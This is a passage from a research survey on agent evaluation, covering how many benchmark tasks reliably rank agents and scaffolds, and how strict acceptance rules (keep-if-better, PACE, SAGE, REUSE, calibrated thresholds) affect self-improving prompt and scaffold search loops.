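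The poor coverage alone is weak evidence against using cheap tasks, because forced decisions on randomly chosen tasks also broke the coverage rule nearly every time on AppWorld and SWE-bench Lite. The missed leads are better evidence, although they come from only four systems. In software repair, Srinivasan and Menzies found that tasks few agents solve cost more, so running cheap tasks first would also favour easy ones, which strong and weak agents may both solve.

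Huang had more success on SWE-bench Lite by sampling more tasks from repositories where the difference between the two systems varied most from task to task. With this method, 75% of the tasks were enough to determine which system scored higher. But Huang used the complete results to identify those repositories, whereas a developer would have to use a pilot or older results.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, chose tasks by difficulty, running new agents only on those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Ndzomga compared the rankings from the reduced and full benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged about 0.94 across seven benchmarks, and 0.93 for agents whose scaffolds had not been used to choose the tasks.

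On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, about 20 tasks of medium difficulty gave a correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. Random sets of the same size averaged 0.90, but individual sets ranged from 0.70 to 0.98. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty therefore mainly protects a developer from an unlucky draw. The hardest tasks did worst in Ndzomga's comparison, with an average correlation of 0.64 across benchmarks.

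A short test of this kind preserves ranks better than scores. When Ndzomga used the selected tasks to predict full scores, the predictions were much less accurate for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds than for those with familiar ones, but the predicted order remained accurate. Before the tasks can be chosen, five to ten agents must complete the whole benchmark, and a stable choice takes about fifteen. EvalAlloc similarly runs its first ten scaffolds on every question.

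### Ranking systems and ranking models

A leaderboard can reliably rank combinations of model and scaffold without reliably ranking the models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) measured this difference using nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a standardised comparison run at Princeton University. The data cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 29,923 task attempts.

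They used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how far a test score depends on the person tested and how far on the choice of questions or examiner. For agents, the method splits the variation in results into several parts:

- $V_m$, differences between models that persist across scaffolds and tasks
- $V_s$, differences between scaffolds that persist across models and tasks
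- $V_{ms}$, the extent to which some models do better with particular scaffolds
- $V_{mt}$ and $V_{st}$, the extent to which particular tasks suit particular models or scaffolds
- $V_e$, everything left over, including run noise.

The reliability of a ranking is the share of the relevant variation that comes from real differences between the things ranked. It has the same form as the shrinkage factor h², which gives the share of a candidate's lead that is real. For fixed systems tested on Q tasks, it is

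$$\frac{V_m+V_s+V_{ms}}{V_m+V_s+V_{ms}+(V_{mt}+V_{st}+V_e)/Q}$$

For models tested with K scaffolds each, it is

$$\frac{V_m}{V_m+V_{ms}/K+V_{mt}/Q+V_e/(QK)}$$

The term $V_{ms}$ counts as a real difference in the first formula and as noise in the second. If a model does well only with one scaffold, that combination is still good, but its score overstates how well the model would do with other scaffolds. Adding tasks doesn't reduce this error because the second formula doesn't divide $V_{ms}$ by the number of tasks.

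Suppose the first five components all equal 1, the leftover variance is 3.3, and a benchmark has 50 tasks and two scaffolds. The reliability is then 0.97 for systems and 0.64 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models only to 0.67, while six scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.83.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern on the real benchmarks, five of which appear below.

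| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| tau-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability for models would rise by at most 0.097. The figures for models are rough estimates because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, a related measure of agreement between the model rankings under two scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

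The higher figures are probably too high for a developer choosing a scaffold for one fixed model, even though that developer is also ranking systems. HAL's systems use many different models, and their scores are probably much more spread out than those of scaffolds from one search. A smaller spread lowers reliability. If a benchmark ranks HAL's systems with a reliability of 0.97, its reliability is only about 0.67 for scaffolds whose true scores have a quarter of the standard deviation and the same noise.

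The figures for models matter if the developer expects to switch models later. A large $V_{ms}$ means that the best scaffold for the old model may not be the best for the new one. Testing the finalists with a second model would then be more useful than running more tasks with the first.

Using several benchmarks can also be better than using more tasks from one. For ranking models across different kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 from a single benchmark and 0.75 from the same number of tasks spread over nine. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give 0.71 for about $8,100, while running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. Using several benchmarks helps only when the developer wants a general-purpose agent, because a developer who needs an agent for software repairs would learn little from airline booking tasks.

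### Fifteen tasks per benchmark

Hardy and colleagues also drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark 500 times and compared the resulting model rankings with the ranking from the full benchmark.

| Tasks per benchmark | Rank correlation | Same model in first place | Average change in rank | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 76% | 5.1 places | 88% |
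| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rank correlation looks excellent, but in about one draw in six, a different model came first than on the full benchmark. A search returns a single scaffold, so whether the top model stays first (third column) matters more to a developer than the rank correlation (second column). A cascade can tolerate these errors better than a final choice can, because the full-benchmark winner only has to be among the scaffolds promoted to the next stage.

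The correlation may also overstate how well a smaller draw reproduces the ranking. An average change of four places at a correlation of 0.93 implies that roughly fifty models were ranked, yet only nine of the 54 models took every benchmark. The procedure averages a model's scores on whichever benchmarks it took, so a model that took mostly easy ones would rank high in the full results and in every smaller draw. Some of the agreement therefore probably reflects which benchmarks each model took. Scaffolds in a search all take the same tasks, so 15 tasks per benchmark probably won't work as well for ranking them.

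### Distant systems and close neighbours

A high overall correlation can hide many mistakes in ranking systems with similar scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore looks separately at pairs with small and large gaps. It studies language models without scaffolds on sets of exam-style questions, including MMLU-Pro. For two models 2 points apart on the full set, none of the methods for choosing ten questions gave the right order more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including random choice, did so more than 90% of the time.

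The gaps were smaller among models of the same size. When Yauney and colleagues compared models with 8 billion parameters on 25 questions, 51% of the pairs were unlikely to keep their order. Ranking similar models consistently often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, random questions did about as well as carefully chosen ones.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows the same contrast for agents. With at least five attempts at each of its 89 tasks, and after a correction for multiple testing, it separates about 77% of the 325 pairs among 26 agents on its public leaderboard, but it clearly separates only one of the 25 pairs with adjacent ranks. More attempts would help little, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having so few tasks. If the difference between two agents' success rates varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 89 tasks can't reliably detect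 a gap below about 7 points, however many times the agents attempt each task.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found much the same on SWE-bench Verified. It grouped agents into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 points and the agents formed three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier.

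The test could still detect a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power, and when Dong and colleagues applied it to ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart, it put each in its own tier. But the largest gap between neighbours in the 2026 top ten was 1.4 points. The same 500 tasks can therefore fully rank agents whose scores are widely spaced but leave agents with closer scores tied.

The number of tasks needed to rank two systems depends heavily on the gap between them, which largely reconciles the different answers to how much of a benchmark is enough. If two systems get different results on 30% of tasks, ranking them correctly 95% of the time takes about 18 shared tasks when the true gap is 20 points, 80 when it is 10, 320 when it is 5, and 2,000 when it is 2. Scaffolds from the same search may disagree less often. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, a 5-point gap takes about 105 tasks and a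 2-point gap about 670.

These numbers are lower than the earlier sample sizes because putting two systems in the right order is easier than proving that they differ. The right order is enough for a developer who has to pick one scaffold, since choosing the worse of two near-equals does little harm. A researcher who reports that one scaffold is better than another has to prove the difference.

A more detailed score can sometimes separate systems that perform similarly without adding tasks. ALE-Bench's official score, which measures how well a program does in a contest, separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, based on whether the program beat the median human, all ten models tied.

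In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tests already measure a quantity such as running time but report only whether it passes a threshold. On one of these tasks, three models passed in every run, but one model's program was typically 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' programs were only 1.3 times as fast. Recording such quantities would give a developer more information from each run. But on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, a few extreme values made the detailed score worse than pass or fail at separating the leaders.

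### Agreement with a ranking that may be wrong

All these replays treat the complete results as the right answer. But most of HAL's benchmarks record only one run per task, as Ndzomga notes, so the full ranking also contains run-to-run noise. On a 50-task software benchmark, a single run might have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. An agent that is truly 3 points better than another would then score lower in about a third of single-run comparisons. A short test that reproduced the full ranking perfectly would also reproduce those mistakes.

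As in the replay by Luo and colleagues, the short test's results count toward the full score, which inflates the agreement between the two rankings. Even if all the agents were equally good, a ranking based on a random half of the tasks would correlate at about 0.7 with the full ranking.

Tasks of medium difficulty make this overlap larger, because their results vary most. Suppose the short test uses 21 of 50 tasks, each with a run variance of 0.23, and the other 29 have a variance of 0.08 each. Even if all the agents were equally good, the correlation between the short and full rankings would be about 0.8. Ndzomga's 0.92 on a benchmark of this size should therefore be compared with 0.8, not zero. It is still clearly higher, so the short test did pick up real differences.

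Errors in the tests that grade the agents are another reason to doubt a complete ranking. Dong and colleagues used stricter tests to recheck software repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified. For the median agent among the top 30, the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of these repairs. Only about three-quarters of the pairs of agents were in the same order in the original and corrected rankings, and 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs that hadn't been tied swapped places. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many adjacent pairs, so almost any disturbance of this size would have changed the order of neighbouring agents.

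*Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, gave a more reassuring result. It found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the fixes had a correlation of 0.958. If a broken task hurts every agent about equally, fixing it changes the scores much more than the order. The 19 agents may also have been further apart in score than the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, which would make their order more stable.

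Even a ranking without run noise or grading errors applies to only one set of tasks and one definition of success. Vrdoljak and colleagues warn that leaderboards understate the uncertainty in a ranking when their intervals account for variation between repeated runs but not for the choice of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that the choice of system can also depend on how researchers label success and weigh it against cost.

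Results from other benchmarks are a better check on a ranking than a subset of its own tasks. Hardy and colleagues compared two rankings of HAL's models with four outside benchmarks. The first used a simple average of HAL scores and agreed with the outside rankings on about 73% of pairs of models. The second used an estimate that adjusted for tasks and scaffolds, and agreed on about 89%. The adjustment looks useful, but each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was statistically clear on its own.

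A developer can run a similar check on the first stage of a cascade by scoring a sample of scaffolds on both the short test and the benchmark's remaining tasks, then comparing the two rankings. Because the two sets of tasks share no results, luck on one can't make the rankings agree. If the short test still predicts the order on the remaining tasks, it is measuring something that will carry over to the next stage.

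## Whether stricter acceptance produces better agents

EvalAlloc's final confirmation stage selects once from a finished list of scaffolds, while many self-improving agents go through a long series of selections. In each round, a model edits the current version (the incumbent), and an acceptance rule determines from the selection-set scores whether the edited version replaces it. The usual rule, keep-if-better, accepts any edit that raises the score.

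A lucky score can do more damage in a loop than in a single choice, because the accepted version becomes the starting point for later edits and its score becomes the one they have to beat. Suppose the accepted version's true accuracy is 60%, but it scored 65% by luck. An edit that raises true accuracy to 63% will score 63% with average luck, and the loop will reject it.

Most loops also reuse the same questions in every round. The incumbent then keeps its lucky score, and a model that sees the scores or the failed questions can write edits that suit those questions. An ordinary significance test assumes that the edit doesn't depend on the test data, so its stated error rate no longer applies.

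Stricter acceptance rules require more evidence for each edit. They accept fewer useless edits but also reject some useful ones, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting agents are better.

### A bet on each edit

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares keep-if-better to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones succeed. The proposed alternative treats each edit as a series of bets:

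1. Run the incumbent and the edited version on the same question.
2. If both succeed or both fail, go on to the next question.
3. If only the edited version succeeds, multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the edit as soon as the total reaches 20. If the questions run out first, keep the incumbent.

If the edit is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the total doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. This holds even though the developer checks after every question, which would invalidate an ordinary test. To reach 20, an edit needs eight wins with no losses, ten with one loss or eleven with two.

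The guarantee covers one edit at a time, so a loop that tested 100 useless edits could still accept five of them on average. The proof doesn't cover edits that depend on earlier results from the same questions, so ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reusing questions to be measured by experiment.

In one experiment, a separate model edited the prompts of three small Qwen2.5 models solving GSM8K math problems. The loop used the same 40 questions to select edits each time, the models answered at temperature 0.7, and no large improvement was available. ZayxShawn checked each accepted edit on 120 other questions at temperature zero and counted it as false if accuracy didn't rise. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

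Most of those false edits did little harm. The smallest model lost 4.9 points over the whole run, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across three runs. The middle model lost 3.1 points, but with a standard deviation of 7.0, and the largest lost nothing even though all its accepted edits counted as false. An edit that changes nothing is false by this definition, and the check can also label good edits as false. If two versions disagree on 10% of questions, an edit with a true gain of 1 point would fail a 120-question check about 40% of the time.

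That experiment left little room for improvement, so a rule could do well only by rejecting edits. In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal greatly improved accuracy. PACE accepted that removal and nothing else. With the middle model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the largest, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, but the keep-if-better results had a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs. When the planted instruction was less harmful, keep-if-better gained 18 points and PACE only 14, because smaller improvements often don't produce enough wins for PACE to accept the edit.

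An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in the main versions of both experiments, so PACE's advantage over keep-if-better came mostly from requiring evidence before accepting a change. The betting method added early stopping, which brought evaluation costs about 18% below those of keep-if-better.

### Counting what an edit breaks

An edit can raise the average score while breaking questions the agent used to solve. For example, keep-if-better accepts an edit that fixes nine questions and breaks eight. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the edits keep-if-better accepted broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the questions the incumbent had already solved, depending on the model and benchmark.

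SAGE runs both versions on the same questions and counts the wins w, which only the edited version solves, and the regressions ℓ, which only the incumbent solves. It accepts an edit that meets three conditions:

1. The wins outweigh the regressions, w − λℓ > 0, where λ is at least 1 and sets how much worse it is to break a question than to fix one.
2. The wins are too numerous to be luck. With m = w + ℓ, the test calculates the chance of at least w wins out of m if each had probability λ/(1 + λ), and requires that chance to be below α.
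3. The regressions make up no more than a share τ of the questions the incumbent solved.

With λ = 1, the second condition is a one-sided McNemar test. Five wins and three regressions give a probability of 36%, while eight wins and no regressions give 0.4%. With λ = 2, the same eight wins give 3.9%, which would barely pass at the 5% level.

Like PACE, SAGE controls the error of one fixed comparison. Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't control errors over a whole run, because the loop reuses its validation questions.

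SAGE was tested on skill documents, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to organise its work and use its tools. The proposals came from SkillOpt, an earlier system that uses the keep-if-better rule, and both rules used the same number of proposals and tokens. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, by 8.7 points on average. For DeepSeek-V4, the score on a set of advanced mathematics problems rose from 34.2% to 48.8%.

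This is the best evidence that a stricter rule can produce a better agent. Run noise alone would be unlikely to put the same rule ahead 20 times, although Wang and colleagues give no error bars or number of repeated searches. They tuned SAGE's λ, α and τ on held-out data separate from the test set, but keep-if-better has nothing to tune, so SAGE may have benefited from extra attempts.

Most of the improvement came without the significance test. A version that used only the paired comparison scored 6.2 points above keep-if-better, and adding the test raised the score by another 2.5 points. Counting wins and regressions can't help by itself, because having more wins than regressions is the same as having a higher score. Unless the 6.2 points are luck, they must come from the extra penalty for regressions or the limit on their number.

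### A guarantee for the whole run

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule called REUSE to limit errors over an entire run while reusing one set of questions. It relies on hiding almost everything about those questions from the model that writes the edits. Each round works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to K edits, using separate development data and the record of earlier decisions.
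2. REUSE runs each edited version and the incumbent on the fixed selection set and counts the wins and losses.
3. It calculates the chance of at least that many wins if every disagreement were a coin toss.
4. Among the edits whose result is below the round's error allowance, it accepts the one with the largest measured gain.
5. It tells the model only which edit it accepted, if any.

The model can still adapt to the selection questions, but only through this list of decisions. For any possible list, the next edits would be the same whatever the selection questions were. REUSE can therefore treat reuse as a problem of multiple comparisons and divide its total error rate α among all the possible histories. In round t, after a earlier acceptances, each edit gets an allowance of

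$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(a+1)(a+2)\,\binom{t-1}{a}\,K^{a+1}}$$

The binomial term and K^a count the histories with *a* acceptances, and the remaining factor of K covers the edits in the current round. The other terms keep the sum over all rounds within α. With α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every edit accepted during the run is a true improvement on the kind of question sampled. REUSE uses part of each allowance for the test and the rest for a lower bound on the total improvement.

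The required evidence grows quickly. If the model proposes eight edits per round and half of each allowance goes to the test, an edit with no losses needs 11 wins in the first round and 53 in round 100, after three acceptances. A selection set of 40 questions cannot provide 53 wins. Choosing one edit per round on the development data, and testing only that one, would reduce the requirement in round 100 to 41 wins.

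Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that classify forest cover from map data, where each evaluation takes little compute. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and they repeated each search 30 times. They measured true improvement on 50,000 examples that no method had seen. With 2,000 selection examples, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted brought no improvement, compared with none of the changes that REUSE accepted.

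The final programs were about equally accurate, however. REUSE improved accuracy by 7.02 points, and taking the best proposal in each round improved it by 7.04, despite 75 false acceptances over the 30 searches. With 10,000 examples, both methods gained 7.19 points. REUSE accepted three to six changes instead of about 14, and its selection score overstated the final gain by less.

A stricter rule can also perform badly even with 2,000 examples. Sun and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction to divide a 5% error rate equally among all 1,600 possible tests in a run. The resulting rule made no false acceptances but improved accuracy by only 2.35 points.

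### The contrary evidence

Hu and Tang pre-registered their hypotheses and design before the first run. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), bank customers' messages into 77 kinds (Banking77), and solving GSM8K problems. Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction and tested four rewrites in each of 20 rounds. The failure examples shown to the models came from a separate pool, so the selection set affected only which rewrites the loop accepted.

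They ran eight loops for each combination of rule, task and set size, and scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The table shows, in percentage points, how keep-if-better did with 16 and 256 selection questions.

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by, 16 questions | Final score too high by, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
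| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also produced better instructions on TREC, although it used 16 times as many executions. On the other two tasks, it mainly brought the selection score closer to held-out accuracy.

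Hu and Tang then tried stricter rules without adding questions. In select-then-confirm, the loop chooses the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. With 16 questions, this ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better (standard error 1.2) over 32 pairs of loops. The shortfall could be chance, but a benefit of more than about a point is unlikely.

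The other rule was a threshold calibrated on earlier pilot runs. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed edit, s the spread of those effects and e the noise in a measured gain. If the errors of different edits are independent, the threshold that gives the greatest expected improvement in one round is

$$\tau=-\mu\,\frac{e^{2}}{s^{2}}$$

When most edits are harmful, μ is negative and an edit's measured gain has to exceed a positive threshold. In one pilot, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, with a spread of 7.2. With those values and a paired variance of 0.1 per question, the threshold is 8.7 points for 16 questions and 0.5 for 256. The version used in the study, which also allowed for errors shared between edits, ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below keep-if-better. It did worst on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, so poor calibration may explain part of the shortfall.

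A standard McNemar test at the 5% level did much worse. With 16 questions, it accepted only three edits in 16 loops on TREC, and the improvement was 7 to 12 points smaller than with keep-if-better.

These results apply most directly to short instructions. Hu and Tang didn't edit agent scaffolds or test tasks that take many steps. The model answered each question only once under each instruction, and select-then-confirm reused its confirmation questions in every round, so the study doesn't show how independent reruns or new confirmation questions would have affected the results.

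### A lucky incumbent blocks later edits

When Hu and Tang tested single decisions with fresh questions, the calibrated threshold did improve the average decision, by 0.77 points over keep-if-better with 16 questions. They suggest that this advantage disappeared over whole runs because reusing questions unintentionally makes keep-if-better stricter, an effect they call lock-in.

An edit's measured gain is its own score minus the incumbent's, so good luck in the incumbent's score lowers the measured gain of every later edit. With 16 questions, the scores of incumbents in the second half of a run included about 14 more points of luck than the starting instruction's score. An edit that shared none of this luck would have to be about 14 points better to tie. Lock-in therefore blocks harmful edits, but it can also block good ones.

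Drawing new selection questions every round removes this barrier. In a small experiment on TREC with 64 questions, the loop then accepted 33 edits over three runs instead of 16, and the true gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. This suggests that lock-in may have been keeping harmful edits out. But the loop with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, and three runs are too few to confirm the explanation.

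*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of excessive lock-in. A language model edited the scaffold, or "harness", of a travel-planning agent. In an early search, one accepted scaffold got a lucky score, and the loop then rejected eight edits in a row.

In later searches, Tian and colleagues ran every newly accepted scaffold four more times on the same 48 tasks and used the average of these independent reruns as the standard for the next round. In three rounds of one search, the accepted scaffolds scored 31.6, 32.7 and 32.3 at acceptance, but only 28.2, 28.8 and 30.5 in the reruns.

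Their acceptance rule was lenient. Among other checks, it rejected an edit whose average over four runs was more than 2 points below the incumbent's. Single-run scores have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so an edit with no effect on performance would fail this check about 11% of the time against a freshly measured incumbent. If the incumbent's score were 3.4 points too high, as in the first of those three rounds, the same edit would fail about 89% of the time.

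With the reruns in place, the loop raised one model's score on held-out tasks from 16.4 to 29.7 and another's from 32.3 to 44.2. Tian and colleagues didn't run the same searches without the reruns, so it's unclear whether the reruns contributed to the improvement. The reruns took 192 executions after each acceptance, compared with 384 to test each round's two proposed edits.

### Auditing the gain on unused questions

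A developer can also leave the acceptance rule alone and check the reported gain afterwards. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 executions, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to test rewrites.

The gains reported by the loops were 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed that bias and reduced the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The error was 7.7 points with a 32-question audit and 4.4 points with a 128-question audit.

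Even with 64 questions, the audit's error is about as large as the average true gain in these loops, 6.2 points. Measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. A 64-question audit is also less useful for a loop with a large selection set. With 256 selection questions, the loop's own report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the audit, although the report was still 1.8 points too high on average.

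The audit stays unbiased only if the developer doesn't use it to choose between versions or to decide when to stop.

### Why the results differ

In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) describe most of these rules as settings of one model. A rule can require a minimum lead in the average score, limit how far the score in any category of task may fall, and use either reused or fresh questions. They prove that, at a given decision, a stricter category limit can only reduce the number of edits that pass. The proof can't show which loop will end with a better agent, because two loops test different edits once their decisions differ.

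Whether stricter acceptance helps depends largely on how many good edits the model proposes. The PACE experiment in which no large gain was available favoured a rule that rejects nearly everything. Hu and Tang's loops started from one-sentence instructions, and on TREC the first rewrite was usually a large improvement, so a strict test could miss most of the available gain by rejecting it. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the task and model.

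Hamm and Zhang tested the later stage of a loop by starting from a prompt that already scored 78% on six types of simple math task. They ran each acceptance rule ten times, with 100 decisions per run and 50 new questions per task type for each decision. The required lead is expressed in standard errors of the measured gain.

| Required lead | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits with no gain | Runs with a fall of over 2 points | Final gain |
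|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 45% | 7 of 10 | 3.7 points |
| 1 standard error | 3.9 | 23% | 0 of 10 | 3.4 points |
| 2 standard errors | 1.2 | 33% | 0 of 10 | 1.3 points |

Requiring a lead of one standard error lost almost none of the gain and prevented the temporary falls. Requiring two standard errors lost most of the gain, and two of the ten runs accepted no edits. This suggests that a moderately strict rule is reasonable once the large early gains have been made, although the experiment used only one small model.

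The size of the selection set also matters. REUSE could require strong evidence because it had at least 2,000 examples, while a strict test on 16 questions can detect only very large gains. In simulations by Hamm and Zhang, a formal guarantee required a 19-point lead when each of six categories had 100 questions. Under that requirement, the loops accepted one edit in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 questions per category and moderate conflict between the categories, a rule with a formal guarantee achieved 86% of the gain possible with perfect measurement.

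When the budget is fixed, more testing leaves less for new proposals. Hu and Tang gave GEPA 1,000 evaluations on TREC with either 16 or 256 validation questions. The true gain was about 19 points in both cases, but the smaller set allowed about ten times as many attempts to write a better prompt. They also tested MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses from a fixed pool of instructions. Given nearly the same pool and number of trials, it gained 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. The larger set helped when it didn't reduce the number of candidates, but it also used 16 times as many evaluations.

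Which failures the proposing model sees may matter as much as the acceptance rule. In another experiment by Hamm and Zhang, keep-if-better used 40 selection questions per task type. The final gain was 44.2 points when the model saw failures only from separate questions and 40.6 when it saw failures from the selection set. With 10 selection questions, the gains were 42.5 and 37.8. A developer with spare questions can therefore try using separate questions for feedback and selection before adopting a stricter test.

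The studies also define success differently. A false acceptance has little effect on the final score if the edit changes nothing or a later edit repairs the damage. It matters more when people use the agent while the loop is still editing it. Hamm and Zhang ran 30 loops without category limits, and in 13 of them at least one task type fell more than 20 points below its starting accuracy at some stage. In one case, average accuracy rose from 39% to 61% while accuracy on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 loops had recovered by the end, so a final test would not have shown these losses.

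Comparing each task type with its starting level prevented such losses in all 15 loops that used it. But those loops gained about 6 points less than the loops that used keep-if-better, which had the highest final gain of the five rules at 44 points. The task-type comparison explains only part of the difference, because the stricter rules also required a lead of two standard errors and used fewer questions per decision.

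SAGE's results are the hardest to reconcile with the others, because it raised final scores in all 20 settings and reduced the share of broken questions in 19 of them. Its skill documents may accumulate damage that later edits rarely repair, whereas the prompts in Hamm and Zhang's experiment recovered. Comparing both rules over repeated searches, and reporting the number of accepted edits and the error bars, would test this explanation.

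Stricter acceptance can't help much if few of the proposed edits bring improvements that carry over to new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared scaffold search with simpler ways of using the same budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the search did no better than simple test-time scaling, which uses extra computation on the tasks themselves, and its improvements carried over poorly to held-out tasks. But when the search adapted the scaffold to a particular task, it beat the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. Rejecting a good edit under a strict rule loses more on tasks like these, where some edits bring large gains, than on Terminal-Bench.
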